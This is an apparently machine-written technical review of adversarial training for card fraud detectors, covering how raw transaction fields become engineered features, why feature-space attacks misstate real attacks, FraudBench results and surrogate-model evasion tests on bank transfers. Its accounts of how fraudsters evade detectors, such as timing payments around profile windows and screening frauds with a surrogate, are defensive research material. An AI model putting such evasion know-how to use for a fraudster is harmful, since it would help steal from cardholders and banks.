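# Adversarial training for fraud detectors when attackers control raw transaction fields and the model sees engineered features

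## How a fraud model sees a transaction

Card fraud detection means deciding, for each payment, whether the person using a card has the right to use it. Banks, payment processors and large online shops do this with machine-learning models and hand-written rules. The models learn from past payments, and their examples of fraud come largely from chargebacks. A chargeback starts when a cardholder notices an unauthorised payment and disputes it to get the money back, as Aparício, Barata and colleagues explain in *ARMS* (2020), a paper from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. The record of the disputed payment then carries the label "fraud".

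Most card fraud losses, at least in Britain, come from payments made without presenting a physical card. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) attributes £423.5m of the 2025 total to these "card-not-present" payments, which are mostly online purchases. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) put 2024 losses on cards issued in the European Economic Area at €1.329 billion, 29% more than a year earlier.

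A fraudster whose payment fails can try a smaller amount, a different hour or another stolen card, and some of those changes will get past a model that would have caught the original. Adversarial training tries to prepare the model for this. The bank alters known frauds the way a fraudster might, keeps the label "fraud" and trains the model on the altered records too. Altering card payments is awkward because the fraudster fills in a checkout form, while the model works from many numbers that the bank computes from that form and the card's history.

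### From checkout to decision

When someone buys something online, the shop sends the bank a card number, an expiry date, an amount, a time and its merchant identifier, and usually some details of the buyer, such as an IP address or a phone number. These are the raw fields, the unprocessed values that belong to one transaction.

Aparício and colleagues split what follows into two steps. First, a feature-engineering step turns the raw fields into engineered features, which are the model's inputs. Then the detection system evaluates the payment. Its model produces a score between 0 and 1, typically an estimate of the probability of fraud, and a set of rules uses the score and the features to choose an action: accept the payment, decline it, or raise an alert for an analyst to review. Several rules can apply at once and lead to conflicting actions, so each has a priority. Organisations choose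 their own scale for the score. *Patching the Blind Spots* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the online marketplace eBay, uses scores from 0 to 1000 and an alert for every payment at or above a cut-off.

All of this has to happen while the buyer waits. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the live system of the payments company Ant International, where the whole workflow must finish within 250 milliseconds. Fetching the histories of the user, card and device typically takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. That is about as long as the model service takes to score the transaction, which averages about 47 milliseconds even with a neural network of nearly seven billion parameters.

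Some systems run the fraud model only after the authorisation decision. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes one such arrangement, in which basic checks (PIN, balance, card status) and a few fast blocking rules decide within milliseconds whether to authorise a payment. The bank then computes features from past behaviour and runs the model, and a high score can lead to a block on the card. This can prevent further fraud on the card, but it doesn't stop the payment that was scored. It also gives the fraudster less clear feedback, since a payment that went through may still lead to a block a little later.

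### Three kinds of engineered feature

*Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), also from Feedzai, uses roughly 250 features that domain experts designed for a production system. The paper sorts the transformations behind such features into three kinds.

Row-by-row maps compute features using only the payment's own fields. For example, they can derive the country Portugal from a phone number that starts with +351, a rough location from a postcode, or a ratio from two numerical fields. Anyone who knows the raw fields and the map can work out the result.

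Profile features summarise a group of transactions over a time window, and here the card's past enters. Suppose a card made these purchases:

- 20, six days ago
- 60, five days ago
- 100, twenty hours ago
- 60, three hours ago

A fraudster now tries to spend 400. Two of the earlier purchases, for 100 and 60, fall within the last 24 hours. Including the new payment, the card's 24-hour count is 3 and its 24-hour sum is 100 + 60 + 400 = 560. On a card unused all week, the same payment would give a count of 1 and a sum of 400. Banks build profiles of merchants as well as cards, so some of a purchase's features also depend on what other customers have been buying at the same shop.

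Higher-order features combine features that the bank has already computed. Melo and colleagues give the example of a z-score, which measures how unusual an amount is for the card. It takes the distance between the new amount and the card's average and divides it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the card's amounts normally vary. The four earlier purchases have a mean of 60. Their squared distances from that mean are 1600, 0, 1600 and 0, which average 800, and the square root of 800 is 28.3. Hence

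$$z = \frac{400 - 60}{28.3} \approx 12.$$

A z-score of 12 is far outside this cardholder's usual spending, whereas a purchase of 100 on the same card would have had a z-score of 1.4. In this example, the 24-hour count and sum include the new payment, while the mean and standard deviation cover only the four purchases before it. These conventions matter once the amount changes.

### What the fraudster sets, and what the fraudster can know

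*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a transaction's features into three groups. The attacker controls some, such as the amount, and knows others but cannot change them, such as the card number. The attacker does not know the rest, mainly the history of earlier transactions.

| Value | For the 400 payment | What determines it | The fraudster's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 400 | The fraudster's choice | Sets it |
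| Time, shop, IP address, phone number | As submitted | The fraudster's choice | Sets them |
| Country of the phone number | Portugal, for +351 | The phone number alone | Can predict it |
| 24-hour count | 3 | Time of payment and card history | Cannot compute it without the history |
| 24-hour sum | 560 | Amount, time and card history | Knows only the 400 |
| Mean and standard deviation of earlier purchases | 60 and 28.3 | Card history | Usually unknown |
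| z-score of the amount | About 12 | Amount and card history | Can push it up or down without knowing where it stands |

The z-score row doesn't fit cleanly on either side of the division, because the fraudster only partly controls the value. A smaller purchase lowers it, at least until the amount reaches the card's average. But whether 400 is extreme or ordinary depends on four purchases that someone else made. A fraudster may also know that banks compute a 24-hour sum without knowing whether this payment will bring it to 400 or 560.

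A fraudster might learn the cardholder's transaction history through malware on the cardholder's device, as earlier research on attacks against banks assumed. Lunghi and colleagues think this takes too much work to do at scale, compared with stealing or cloning a card. They also point to evidence that most fraudsters seem to take no notice of the cardholder's habits before their first fraud on a newly stolen card. Merchant profiles are even harder to reconstruct. In an earlier paper, *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues mention one useful feature, the average number of recent frauds at a payment terminal, that neither ordinary users nor fraudsters can normally observe.

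### Rare events and low false positive rates

Fraudulent transactions are far rarer than legitimate ones, which statisticians call class imbalance. This makes accuracy close to worthless as a measure of a fraud classifier. *Card and ATM fraud on the decline* (Millet News, 2026) cites Bank of Greece figures that put fraud at 0.013% of card transactions in 2025, or one in about 7,600. The Paypers gives 0.015% for cards issued in the European Economic Area in the first half of 2023. At the Greek rate, a model that approved every payment would be right 99.987% of the time and catch no fraud.

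Fraud teams therefore count errors within each class. Aparício and colleagues treat an alert or a refusal as a positive decision. On a fraud, that is a true positive; on a legitimate payment, a false positive. Accepting a fraud is a false negative. Two rates follow:

- Recall is the share of frauds that the system flags.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of legitimate payments that it flags by mistake.

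A fraud team chooses between them by moving the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more fraud and bothers more honest customers.

At the Greek rate of fraud, 130 of every million payments are fraudulent. A system with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the rest. If it also caught 58% of the frauds, or about 75, only one alert in 134 would be correct. Online payments carry more fraud than card payments overall, so an online-only system would do better. The Fraud Detection Handbook notes that investigators can check only a few alerts a day and may start ignoring them when too many prove false. Each legitimate payment that the system refuses is also a lost sale.

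This is why detectors use strict cut-offs. Ant International's three competing models could each intervene on 0.5% of payments. Because fraud is so rare, this is nearly the same as limiting the false positive rate. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a detector whose cut-off is set by a false-positive budget, with no recall target. As traffic drifts, the operators re-estimate the cut-off from recent scores to keep false positives within that budget.

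Performance at an FPR of 20% is then of no interest to anyone, and a good metric should leave it out. The partial AUC, or pAUC, does so. Write R(u) for the recall that the model reaches when the cut-off allows a false positive rate of u. The normalised pAUC at a 1% limit is the average of R(u) over the range from 0 to 1%:

$$\text{pAUC} = \frac{1}{0.01}\int_0^{0.01} R(u)\,du.$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that guesses at random flags frauds and legitimate payments at the same rate, so R(u) = u, and its average over the range is 0.005. The ordinary model that Melo and colleagues trained before any adversarial training has a pAUC of 0.42. This is well above chance, although the same number would be below chance on the more familiar full AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The model's recall at an FPR of exactly 1% is 0.58. Its pAUC is lower because it averages in the stricter cut-offs,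 where the model catches less fraud.

The fraud rate in Melo and colleagues' data is far above that of a live payment stream. They kept every card with at least one fraud and only 5% of the cards without any, which gave about 180 million transactions with a fraud rate of 0.29%. They then kept only the card-not-present payments, some 34 million, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. This sampling affects recall and FPR fairly little, because each is calculated within a single class. The share of alerts that are correct does not carry over to live traffic, because it depends on the fraud rate. At a 1.2% fraud rate, the same recall and FPR would make about 41% of alerts correct. The measured FPR may not match the rate on ordinary traffic either, because legitimate payments on cards that suffered fraud are over-represented.

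### Boosted trees

The model in that experiment is a set of boosted trees. A decision tree is a series of threshold tests that ends in a number. One tree might split first on whether the z-score exceeds 4 and then on whether the 24-hour count exceeds 2; the 400 payment passes both tests and lands in a leaf that adds, say, 0.8 to its suspicion. A single small tree is a poor detector. Boosting builds hundreds or thousands of them in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones leave. For a row of engineered features x′ the total is

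$$F(x') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta\, h_t(x'),$$

where h_t is the t-th tree and η, the learning rate, shrinks each contribution so that no single tree dominates. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−F)) turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. LightGBM and XGBoost are the two widely used libraries. For scale, the LightGBM part of one experimental detector at eBay has 2,219 trees over 500 features.

Qu and colleagues write that boosted trees dominate fraud classification on tabular data. Trees handle columns of mixed types and scales well, and they run quickly. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* gives speed and precision under a latency limit as its reasons for choosing LightGBM, and Melo and colleagues cite benchmark evidence that trees beat deep learning on tabular data.

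That last argument is weaker now. Han and colleagues compared their transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, with Ant International's production boosted trees on live card payments from June to October 2026. In the first phase, the models scored payments without acting on them. The 0.5% of payments that the transformer ranked riskiest contained 29.79% of the risky transactions, compared with 7.39% for the trees. Over the whole trial, the loss rate on traffic assigned to the transformer was 37.88% lower. Some of the improvement may come from richer inputs, because the transformer also uses raw payment histories and a graph of connections between users. Even so, the trial gives reason to doubt, as of late 2026, that trees are the best detector a large payment company can build. Trees remain common, and the transformer also takes engineered features as inputs, so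 what a fraudster types still differs from what the model receives.

The output of a tree model changes in steps, which matters a great deal for adversarial training because there is no gradient to follow towards a lower fraud score. If no tree has a threshold that separates a payment of 390 from an otherwise identical payment of 400, either on the amount itself or on a feature computed from it, the two get the same score. At a slightly lower amount, the score may suddenly drop.

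### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Training normally chooses the model's parameters θ to make a loss J small on average. For a fraud with score p, the usual loss is −ln p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. A fraudster wants a low score, and therefore a high loss.

Adversarial training puts both aims into one expression. Melo and colleagues write the attacker's side as a maximisation of the loss over a set Δ of allowed changes. Adding the training step around it, first for changes made directly to the model's inputs, gives

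$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta,\; x'_i + \delta,\; y_i).$$

Here x′ᵢ is the row of engineered features for payment i, yᵢ is its correct label and δ is the change. The inner step finds the worst allowed change to each payment for the current model. The outer step fits the model to the changed payments, keeping their correct labels. The two steps have to alternate because the changes that fool a model depend on the model, so changes prepared before training probably won't fool the trained model.

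This form suits images, where an attacker can alter the very pixels that the model receives. A card fraudster has no such access, and a free choice of δ can produce a row of features that no real payment would generate. So the transformation has to go inside:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} J\big(\theta,\; f(x_i + \delta,\; X_{-i}),\; y_i\big).$$

Now xᵢ holds the raw fields of payment i, X₋ᵢ holds the other transactions, and f is the whole feature-engineering step. The change δ applies to the raw fields, and the model receives the output of f. In the running example, δ can replace the 400 or move the payment to another hour. It cannot change the 20, 60, 100 and 60, which belong to X₋ᵢ, and it cannot set the z-score directly, because f computes it from the amount and the history. The plus sign is loose notation, since swapping one card number for another is replacement, not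 addition. For legitimate payments δ is zero, because Melo and colleagues attack only the frauds, on the grounds that honest customers have no reason to disguise themselves.

Moving the feature function f inside the maximization makes the problem more realistic but much harder to solve. Each candidate change to a transaction requires recomputing its features, some of which depend on many other transactions. Because a tree model's score has no usable gradient, the bank has to search for the inner maximum and may miss it. If the search is poor, the model trains against weaker attacks than the formula specifies.

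Computation can't determine Δ, so someone has to decide which raw fields a fraudster can change and by how much. In their 2023 paper, Lunghi and colleagues warn against erring in either direction. A bank that underestimates fraudsters stays exposed to the first effective attack, while a bank that overestimates them raises more false alarms on honest customers or misses more ordinary fraud every day.

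## Why changing engineered features directly misstates the attack

The obvious shortcut is a feature-space attack, which drops the feature function f and lets the simulated attacker edit the model's inputs directly, as in the simpler min-max formula. This avoids recomputing features for every candidate change. Software for attacking image classifiers can run the attack on any table of numbers, and the bank doesn't have to specify how it computed any of the columns.

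Changing engineered features directly can both overstate and understate what a fraudster can do. It allows records that no payment could produce, and it can leave out large changes that are easy for the fraudster to make, such as using a different stolen card.

### No way back from the features

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the difficulty in general terms, using Android malware as its test case. It distinguishes the problem space, which holds real objects such as apps, from the feature space, which holds the numeric vectors that a model receives. A feature mapping φ turns an object z into a vector x = φ(z). For card fraud, φ is the feature-engineering step f, and z is the payment together with its history.

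An attacker working in feature space looks for a change δ such that the model scores x + δ as legitimate. To use it, the attacker then needs a real object z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Finding that object is the inverse feature-mapping problem, and its difficulty depends on φ:

- If φ is invertible, each vector has exactly one object behind it, and the attacker can compute that object.
- If φ is differentiable but not invertible, the attacker can follow the gradient of the score back through φ to see how to adjust the object.
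- If φ is neither, the attacker has to change real objects, compute their features and see what happens to the score.

Pierazzi and colleagues class software as a domain where the mapping from raw inputs to features is neither invertible nor differentiable, and card profiles belong there too. Many different payment histories give a 24-hour count of 3 and a sum of 560, so the features don't determine the payments. Other feature vectors match no possible history, such as a count of 1, a mean of 40 and a sum of 900 over the same payments, since one payment with a mean of 40 has a sum of 40. The count also has no gradient to follow, because it drops from 3 to 2 in a single step when an old purchase leaves the window.

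The 400 payment from the earlier example had purchases of 100 and 60 before it, twenty hours and three hours earlier. If the cardholder buys nothing else in the meantime, the fraudster's options include these:

| What the fraudster does | Amount | 24-hour count | 24-hour sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays now | 400 | 3 | 560 |
| Pays a smaller amount now | 150 | 3 | 310 |
| Waits five hours | 400 | 2 | 460 |
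| Waits 22 hours | 400 | 1 | 400 |

For any amount a, the sum can only be a + 160, a + 60 or a, depending on how long the fraudster waits. A typical feature-space attack searches a small box around the original values without enforcing this constraint. The box might include a count of 2.9 with a sum of 548, which no transaction history can produce. It would exclude a count of 1 with a sum of 400, which the fraudster can produce by waiting until the next day.

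Raising a count is no easier. Melo and colleagues consider an attack that changes a card's 24-hour count directly from 5 to 12. To produce that change in the raw data, someone would have to move the timestamps of several other transactions into the window. This would also change other features that depend on those transactions, such as the totals for the shops where they took place. A fraudster could make seven extra purchases instead, but the bank would score each one, and they would also raise the card's total spending.

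Pierazzi and colleagues call features that change because the object has to stay valid "side-effect features" and write them as an extra vector η. The attacker aims for x + δ but ends up at x + δ + η, and η can raise or lower the score.

They also prove two results. First, if the allowed feature changes include everything that real changes can cause, a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does, so a model that withstands every allowed change is also safe from real attacks. Second, inferring a real attack from a feature-space attack requires a much stronger condition, that the attacker has a real transformation for every allowed feature change. This is true of pixels but not of card profiles. The small box fails even the weaker first condition, because waiting a day moves the fraudster's features outside it. A bank could enlarge the box to cover every real option, but it would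 then train the model against a great many impossible records, which would probably worsen its ordinary performance.

### An altered fraud with no payment behind it

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains a logistic regression on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, then attacks it. To protect customers, the dataset's publishers had replaced most of the fields with 28 anonymous principal components, V1 to V28, each a weighted sum of the original fields. Only time and amount kept their meaning.

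The attack was the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every input up or down by the same distance, whichever way increases the model's error. With a distance of 2.2, the share of frauds caught fell from 0.92 to 0.56. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled the logistic regression, 34 also fooled a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees.

Fok and colleagues print one of the altered frauds, whose time went from 48,884 to 48,886.2 and whose amount went from 19.73 to 17.53. All 28 components also moved by about 2.2, which is more than the original absolute value of 22 of them. V19, for example, went from −0.002 to −2.202. Fok and colleagues conclude from the small changes in time and amount that the attack targets abstract features and leaves the transaction details alone. But the method moves all 30 inputs by the same magnitude, and 2.2 is tiny relative to a time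 of 48,884.

The experiment alters the record without identifying a payment that would produce it. Without the weights and the original fields, an outsider can't tell which shop, card or hour would yield those 28 numbers, or whether any would. The experiment shows that both models are sensitive to changes in their inputs, but it gives no evidence that a fraudster could make those changes.

### FraudBench: one attack, four ways of counting

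*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares the same attack with and without the rules on four public datasets, one of which concerns loan defaults, not fraud.

| Dataset | Records | Positive cases | Content | Rules for a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 284,807 | 0.17% | The anonymised card payments that Fok and colleagues used | None |
| IEEE-CIS | 590,540 | 3.5% | Online payment fraud | Valid categories; no negative amounts or counts |
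| LCLD | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Lending Club loan defaults | Instalment formula; open accounts cannot exceed total accounts; valid loan term |
| Sparkov | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Simulated card payments | Valid categories and ranges |

The main target was a small neural network, and the attack took ten gradient steps. Its size limit was 0.1 in processed feature space. Since the researchers had standardised the numerical columns, each could move by at most a tenth of its standard deviation. They compared four protocols:

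- **Protocol A** applies no rules.
- **Protocol B** runs the same attack and afterwards throws out every record that breaks a rule.
- **Protocol C1** repairs the record after each step, so that the attack continues from the repaired version.
- **Protocol C2** adds a mask to C1, freezing fields that the attacker couldn't edit, such as credit-bureau records.

The repair in C1 addresses whether a record could exist (feasibility), while the mask in C2 addresses whether this attacker could produce it (capability).

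On the loan data, the repair uses the standard instalment formula. For a loan of P at a monthly interest rate r over t months,

$$\text{instalment} = \frac{P\,r(1+r)^t}{(1+r)^t - 1}.$$

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 332.14. An unconstrained attack can lower the instalment to 320 without changing anything else, which makes the record invalid. Under C1, the program replaces the instalment with the formula's value, so the attack can lower it only by changing the loan amount, the rate or the term.

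Zeng and colleagues then counted the records that changed the network's prediction and satisfied all the rules. The figures include fractions because they are averages over three random seeds.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards (B) | Repaired during the attack (C1) | Repaired and masked (C2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

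A lender that relied on Protocol B would think its model almost immune. In fact, 3.7 only measures how rarely an attack that ignores the rules happens to satisfy them. An attack of the same size that respects the rules from the start succeeds hundreds of times more often. (By the paper's definition, the counts include changes in both directions, so some may be good loans that the network came to reject.)

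On the loan data, the attacker who can edit fewer fields does better because more of the changed predictions come from valid records. Zeng and colleagues report that share as 73.2% under C1 and 100% under C2. Dividing the counts of valid successes by those shares gives about 2,830 changed predictions in both cases, so the mask left the attack about as strong as before. Most likely, the mask froze fields such as the account totals, whose rules the instalment repair doesn't enforce. Editing the fields that borrowers control was enough to change the network's predictions.

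On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 changed predictions under C1 and 4.3 under C2, so the mask removed most of the attack's strength. Zeng and colleagues attribute the contrast with the loans to how much the fields an attacker can edit overlap with the fields a model relies on. The overlap is large for the loans and small for IEEE-CIS, where much of the predictive information is in fields that the company controls.

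Under the procedure that Zeng and colleagues describe, the size limit also prevents the attack from changing a category. The network receives a category as a set of columns, with 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. An attack of size 0.1 can lower the 1 to 0.9 and raise a 0 to 0.1, but the repair then picks the column with the largest value, which is always the original category. The attack can therefore never turn a Visa payment into a Mastercard payment, which a fraudster with two stolen cards can do easily.

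Their defence results use the area under the precision-recall curve, or PR-AUC. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and PR-AUC averages it over all levels of recall. A random model's PR-AUC roughly equals the share of positive cases, which is 0.20 in the loan data and 0.035 in IEEE-CIS. PR-AUC results cannot be compared with Melo and colleagues' partial AUC.

| Dataset and protocol | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, ensemble |
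|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, C2 | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS, C2 | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov, C2 | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD, A | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets that have rules, most on the loans. On the loans and IEEE-CIS, the trained network scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did on clean data, so some of the gain may come from a better network overall rather than resistance to attack. It is hard to separate the two, or to tell how much the training lowered clean scores, if at all, because the paper gives clean scores only for the undefended network. On CCFD there was no gain, but scores varied so much between seeds that small differences mean little.

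Clipping limits values to within three standard deviations of the mean. It rarely affects an attack that shifts values by a tenth of a standard deviation, and it may remove the extreme values that reveal fraud. The ensemble averages the predictions of the neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. It did best on CCFD but performed very poorly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

These results don't show how adversarial training works for boosted trees, because only the neural network received it. The gradient attack also doesn't work on XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost with a random-search attack, but only under Protocols A and B, and on IEEE-CIS the ranking reversed between the two. Without rules, the neural network was the most robust, at 0.109 against 0.037 for XGBoost. After filtering, XGBoost led, at 0.548 against 0.432 for the neural network.

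Even C2 is an attack on processed features. Zeng and colleagues derive the mask from a list of editable raw fields, but the attack changes the processed columns and never recomputes a card's profile from its earlier transactions. They also treat each dataset as a static table and describe the 0.1 limit as a stress test, not a model of what an attack would cost.

### The case for the shortcut

A constrained feature-space attack may still be good enough. In *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) argue that it is a realistic test and takes a fraction of the effort of changing real objects. They write each rule for a valid record as a penalty. For the rule that open accounts cannot exceed total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), which is zero when the record follows the rule. The attack tries to raise the model's error while bringing the penalties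 to zero. However, they acknowledge that a company may compute further features after the attacker has submitted the input.

Enforcing basic validity takes little extra computation. In a test on network traffic, *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that an attack designed for images produced values as high as 247,739 in a field that should mark one category per record. A constrained version kept the categories valid and took only slightly longer to run.

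Many papers study attacks that change engineered features directly, but few concern payments. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers, five of which focus on finance. It leaves out attacks that change the data before feature extraction, which is how a fraudster attacks.

The best evidence on whether unrealistic examples can still train a robust model comes from other fields. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained models on unrealistic examples that take little compute to generate, then attacked those models with a realistic method. For comparison, they also trained models on the realistic attack. The table gives each model's accuracy under the realistic attack, in percent.

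| Task | Ordinary training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text: film reviews | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 |
| Text: offensive tweets | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 |
| Text: news topics | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 |
| Botnet traffic: Neris | 0.00 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic: Rbot | 84.85 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic: Virut | 70.84 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.25 | 76.83 | 95.24 |

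For text, the attack that needed less compute added typing errors to words, and the realistic one replaced words with synonyms. Training on the typing errors gave some protection, but much less than training on the synonyms.

In botnet detection (botnets are networks of hijacked computers), a model trained on examples made by changing features directly resisted every realistic attack, even though none of those examples satisfied the known rules of network traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that both kinds of attack moved the features in nearly the same direction and relied most on the same one, a count of bytes sent from port 443. However, the "realistic" attack also changed features directly, though under constraints. Its design guarantees that matching traffic can exist, but nobody altered live traffic to test the models.

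For malware, changing features directly failed as a substitute for the realistic attack. The realistic attack modified actual Windows programs and ran them to check that they still worked, which took 45 seconds per example, against 0.002 seconds for the fastest method. The target was a random forest, so this is the closest of the three cases to a boosted-tree fraud model. Feature-level examples that satisfied every rule the researchers had written down were no better than the other feature-level examples. They gave an accuracy of 75.75%, slightly below that of ordinary training, and using four times as many didn't help. The real modifications were far larger than the feature-level ones and changed the features in different directions.

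So the outcome depended on whether the quickly generated examples resembled the real attack in direction, size and choice of features, not on whether they were valid. Invalid examples protected the botnet detector, but examples that passed the written rules did nothing for the malware detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues didn't test payments, but a card reset, which sends all of a card's profiles back to their starting values at once, seems much closer to the malware case. A slightly smaller purchase might be closer to the botnet case.

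Experts don't always have to write the rules themselves. The system in *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) learns them from a table of genuine records. It looks for denial constraints, each of which lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For card profiles, one might be that no record has a count and a mean at or below another's but a larger sum. An impossible record with a count of 1, a mean of 40 and a sum of 900 breaks this rule when compared with a genuine record with a count of 2, a mean of 50 and a sum of 100. If the impossible record's sum were 90 instead, it would pass this comparison but still be impossible.

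After learning the constraints, CaFA alters a record to fool a neural network, then uses a logic solver to find a nearby record that satisfies the constraints. On data about a bank's marketing campaign, 5,000 learned constraints accepted 88.3% of genuine records and detected 75.1% of deliberate violations. An older method produced about 51,000 constraints, which accepted 99.1% of genuine records but detected only 7.9% of violations. On a phishing dataset, 87.6% of CaFA's attempts fooled the network with records that satisfied the older method's constraints, compared with at most 60% in earlier work.

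Ben-Tov and colleagues then tested CaFA on 11 real phishing pages, editing each page by hand to match the features the attack produced. At best, about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. The learned constraints did no better than a version of the attack that only tried to change as few features as possible, because they did not capture subtle relations between the links on a page.

The number of engineered features an attack changes is a poor guide to whether a card fraudster could carry it out. When a fraudster lowers an amount, the z-score changes, and so does every sum that includes the payment, whether over an hour, a day or a week. The fraudster cannot alter two of those features and leave the rest alone. Perfect constraints on the engineered features would not solve the problem either. A count of 12 and a matching sum might be possible for some card, but this fraudster may be unable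 to reach those values from this card's history.

### When the shortcut is defensible

A feature-space attack is reasonable when the model's inputs are the raw fields, or when the tester can recompute every derived value from the same row, as with the loan instalment. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) defends constrained attacks on similar grounds, because numerical features in its datasets represent the objects directly, but warns that this may not hold for malware. A fraud model may also have a few inputs that are not used to compute any profile, and Pierazzi and colleagues show that an attacker who can set some features freely can restrict the search to those.

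The shortcut can also serve as a quick first test. A model that fails under tiny valid changes to editable fields, as the loan network did, is worth investigating. A pass is harder to interpret because the real attack may be a large change that the size limit excludes.

Changing profile features directly doesn't work because the altered row lacks the information needed to check whether a fraudster could produce it. Two payments with identical features can have different ones after a five-hour delay if the earlier purchases on the two cards happened at different times. The bank needs those earlier transactions to find out which feature values a fraudster can reach, and once it has them, it can change the raw payment and recompute the features. Some researchers have gone further and tested detectors with attacks submitted as whole transactions.

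## Tests of evasion through raw transactions

Lunghi, Simitsis and Bontempi (2026) reviewed research on attacks against card fraud detectors and found only a few attempts to adapt attacks to card fraud detection. Reported success rates range from near zero to 100%, depending partly on what the researchers let the attacker know and how they counted a success.

### Bank transfers and a surrogate model

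*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tests attacks on six detectors using two datasets of online bank transfers from one Italian banking group. One dataset holds 548,833 transactions from 2012 and 2013, and the other holds 470,801 from October 2014 to February 2015. Neither contained known frauds, so the researchers worked with bank staff to add artificial ones, about 1% of the total. These imitate two common schemes, in which criminals log in with stolen credentials or malware hijacks a transfer on the victim's device.

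The simulated attacker first trains a surrogate, a private model meant to imitate the bank's detector. For each planned fraud, the attacker combines a candidate payment with the victim's past transactions, computes the features and runs the surrogate. If the surrogate flags the payment, the attacker drops it. This avoids the inverse feature-mapping problem, because the attacker starts with a payment that can exist and computes the features from it.

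The attacker can choose only the amount and time of each payment. The money has to go to an accomplice's account, and the connection comes from a domestic IP address. Each of the three scenarios also fixes the amount, so a run searches only over timing. The attacker plans 20 payments of €2,500 per victim in the first scenario, 10 of €10,000 in the second and 5 of €15,000 in the third.

Carminati and colleagues tested four levels of knowledge:

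- **No knowledge of the detector (black box).** The attacker trains the surrogate on the older dataset and guesses which features the bank uses.
- **The bank's data (black box with data).** The attacker has the detector's training data but still has to guess the features and the type of model.
- **The feature definitions (gray box).** The attacker knows how the bank computes its features but has only the older dataset.
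- **Full knowledge (white box).** The surrogate is a copy of the detector.

The evasion rate is the share of submitted frauds that the detector passes when the bank flags the 1% of payments with the highest scores. The table gives this rate for the first scenario. For comparison, the table's first column of figures gives the share of ordinary artificial frauds that each detector missed in validation, calculated from the published recall.

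| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | No knowledge | Bank's data | Feature definitions | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 3.8% | 63% | 57% | 65% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85% | 89% | 88% | 100% |
| XGBoost | 6.4% | 80% | 76% | 84% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 53.8% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Active learning | 10.3% | 54% | 45% | 64% | 100% |
| BankSealer | 88.5% | 95% | 94% | Not tested | 100% |

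The active-learning detector combines anomaly scores with a random forest that learns from analysts' feedback. BankSealer, which the partner bank was using at the time, builds a profile of each customer's habits. Its 95% miss rate is not much higher than the 88.5% it already had on ordinary frauds. Carminati and colleagues kept the bank analysts' settings, which mainly treated foreign transfers as suspicious.

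Detection results also depend on the alert cut-off. An earlier paper, *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018), tested BankSealer against an attacker who knew its models and imitated customers' normal behaviour. BankSealer still detected up to 80% of those frauds, with a false positive rate below 10%. A bank that can inspect only 1% of payments couldn't review anything close to that many alerts.

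The attack greatly increased the share of frauds missed by the random forest and XGBoost, which missed few ordinary frauds. Some of that increase may come from the amounts and timing of the planned payments rather than from the surrogate's screening. Sending the detectors the same planned payments without screening them would separate the two effects, but the researchers report no such test.

Of the six models, XGBoost is the closest to the boosted trees in Melo and colleagues' experiment. When the attacker had less than full knowledge, the evasion rate against XGBoost ranged from 73% to 93% across the three scenarios, compared with 52% to 65% against the random forest. The attack did better against XGBoost in every comparison, even though all the surrogates at those knowledge levels were random forests, which might be expected to transfer best to another random forest.

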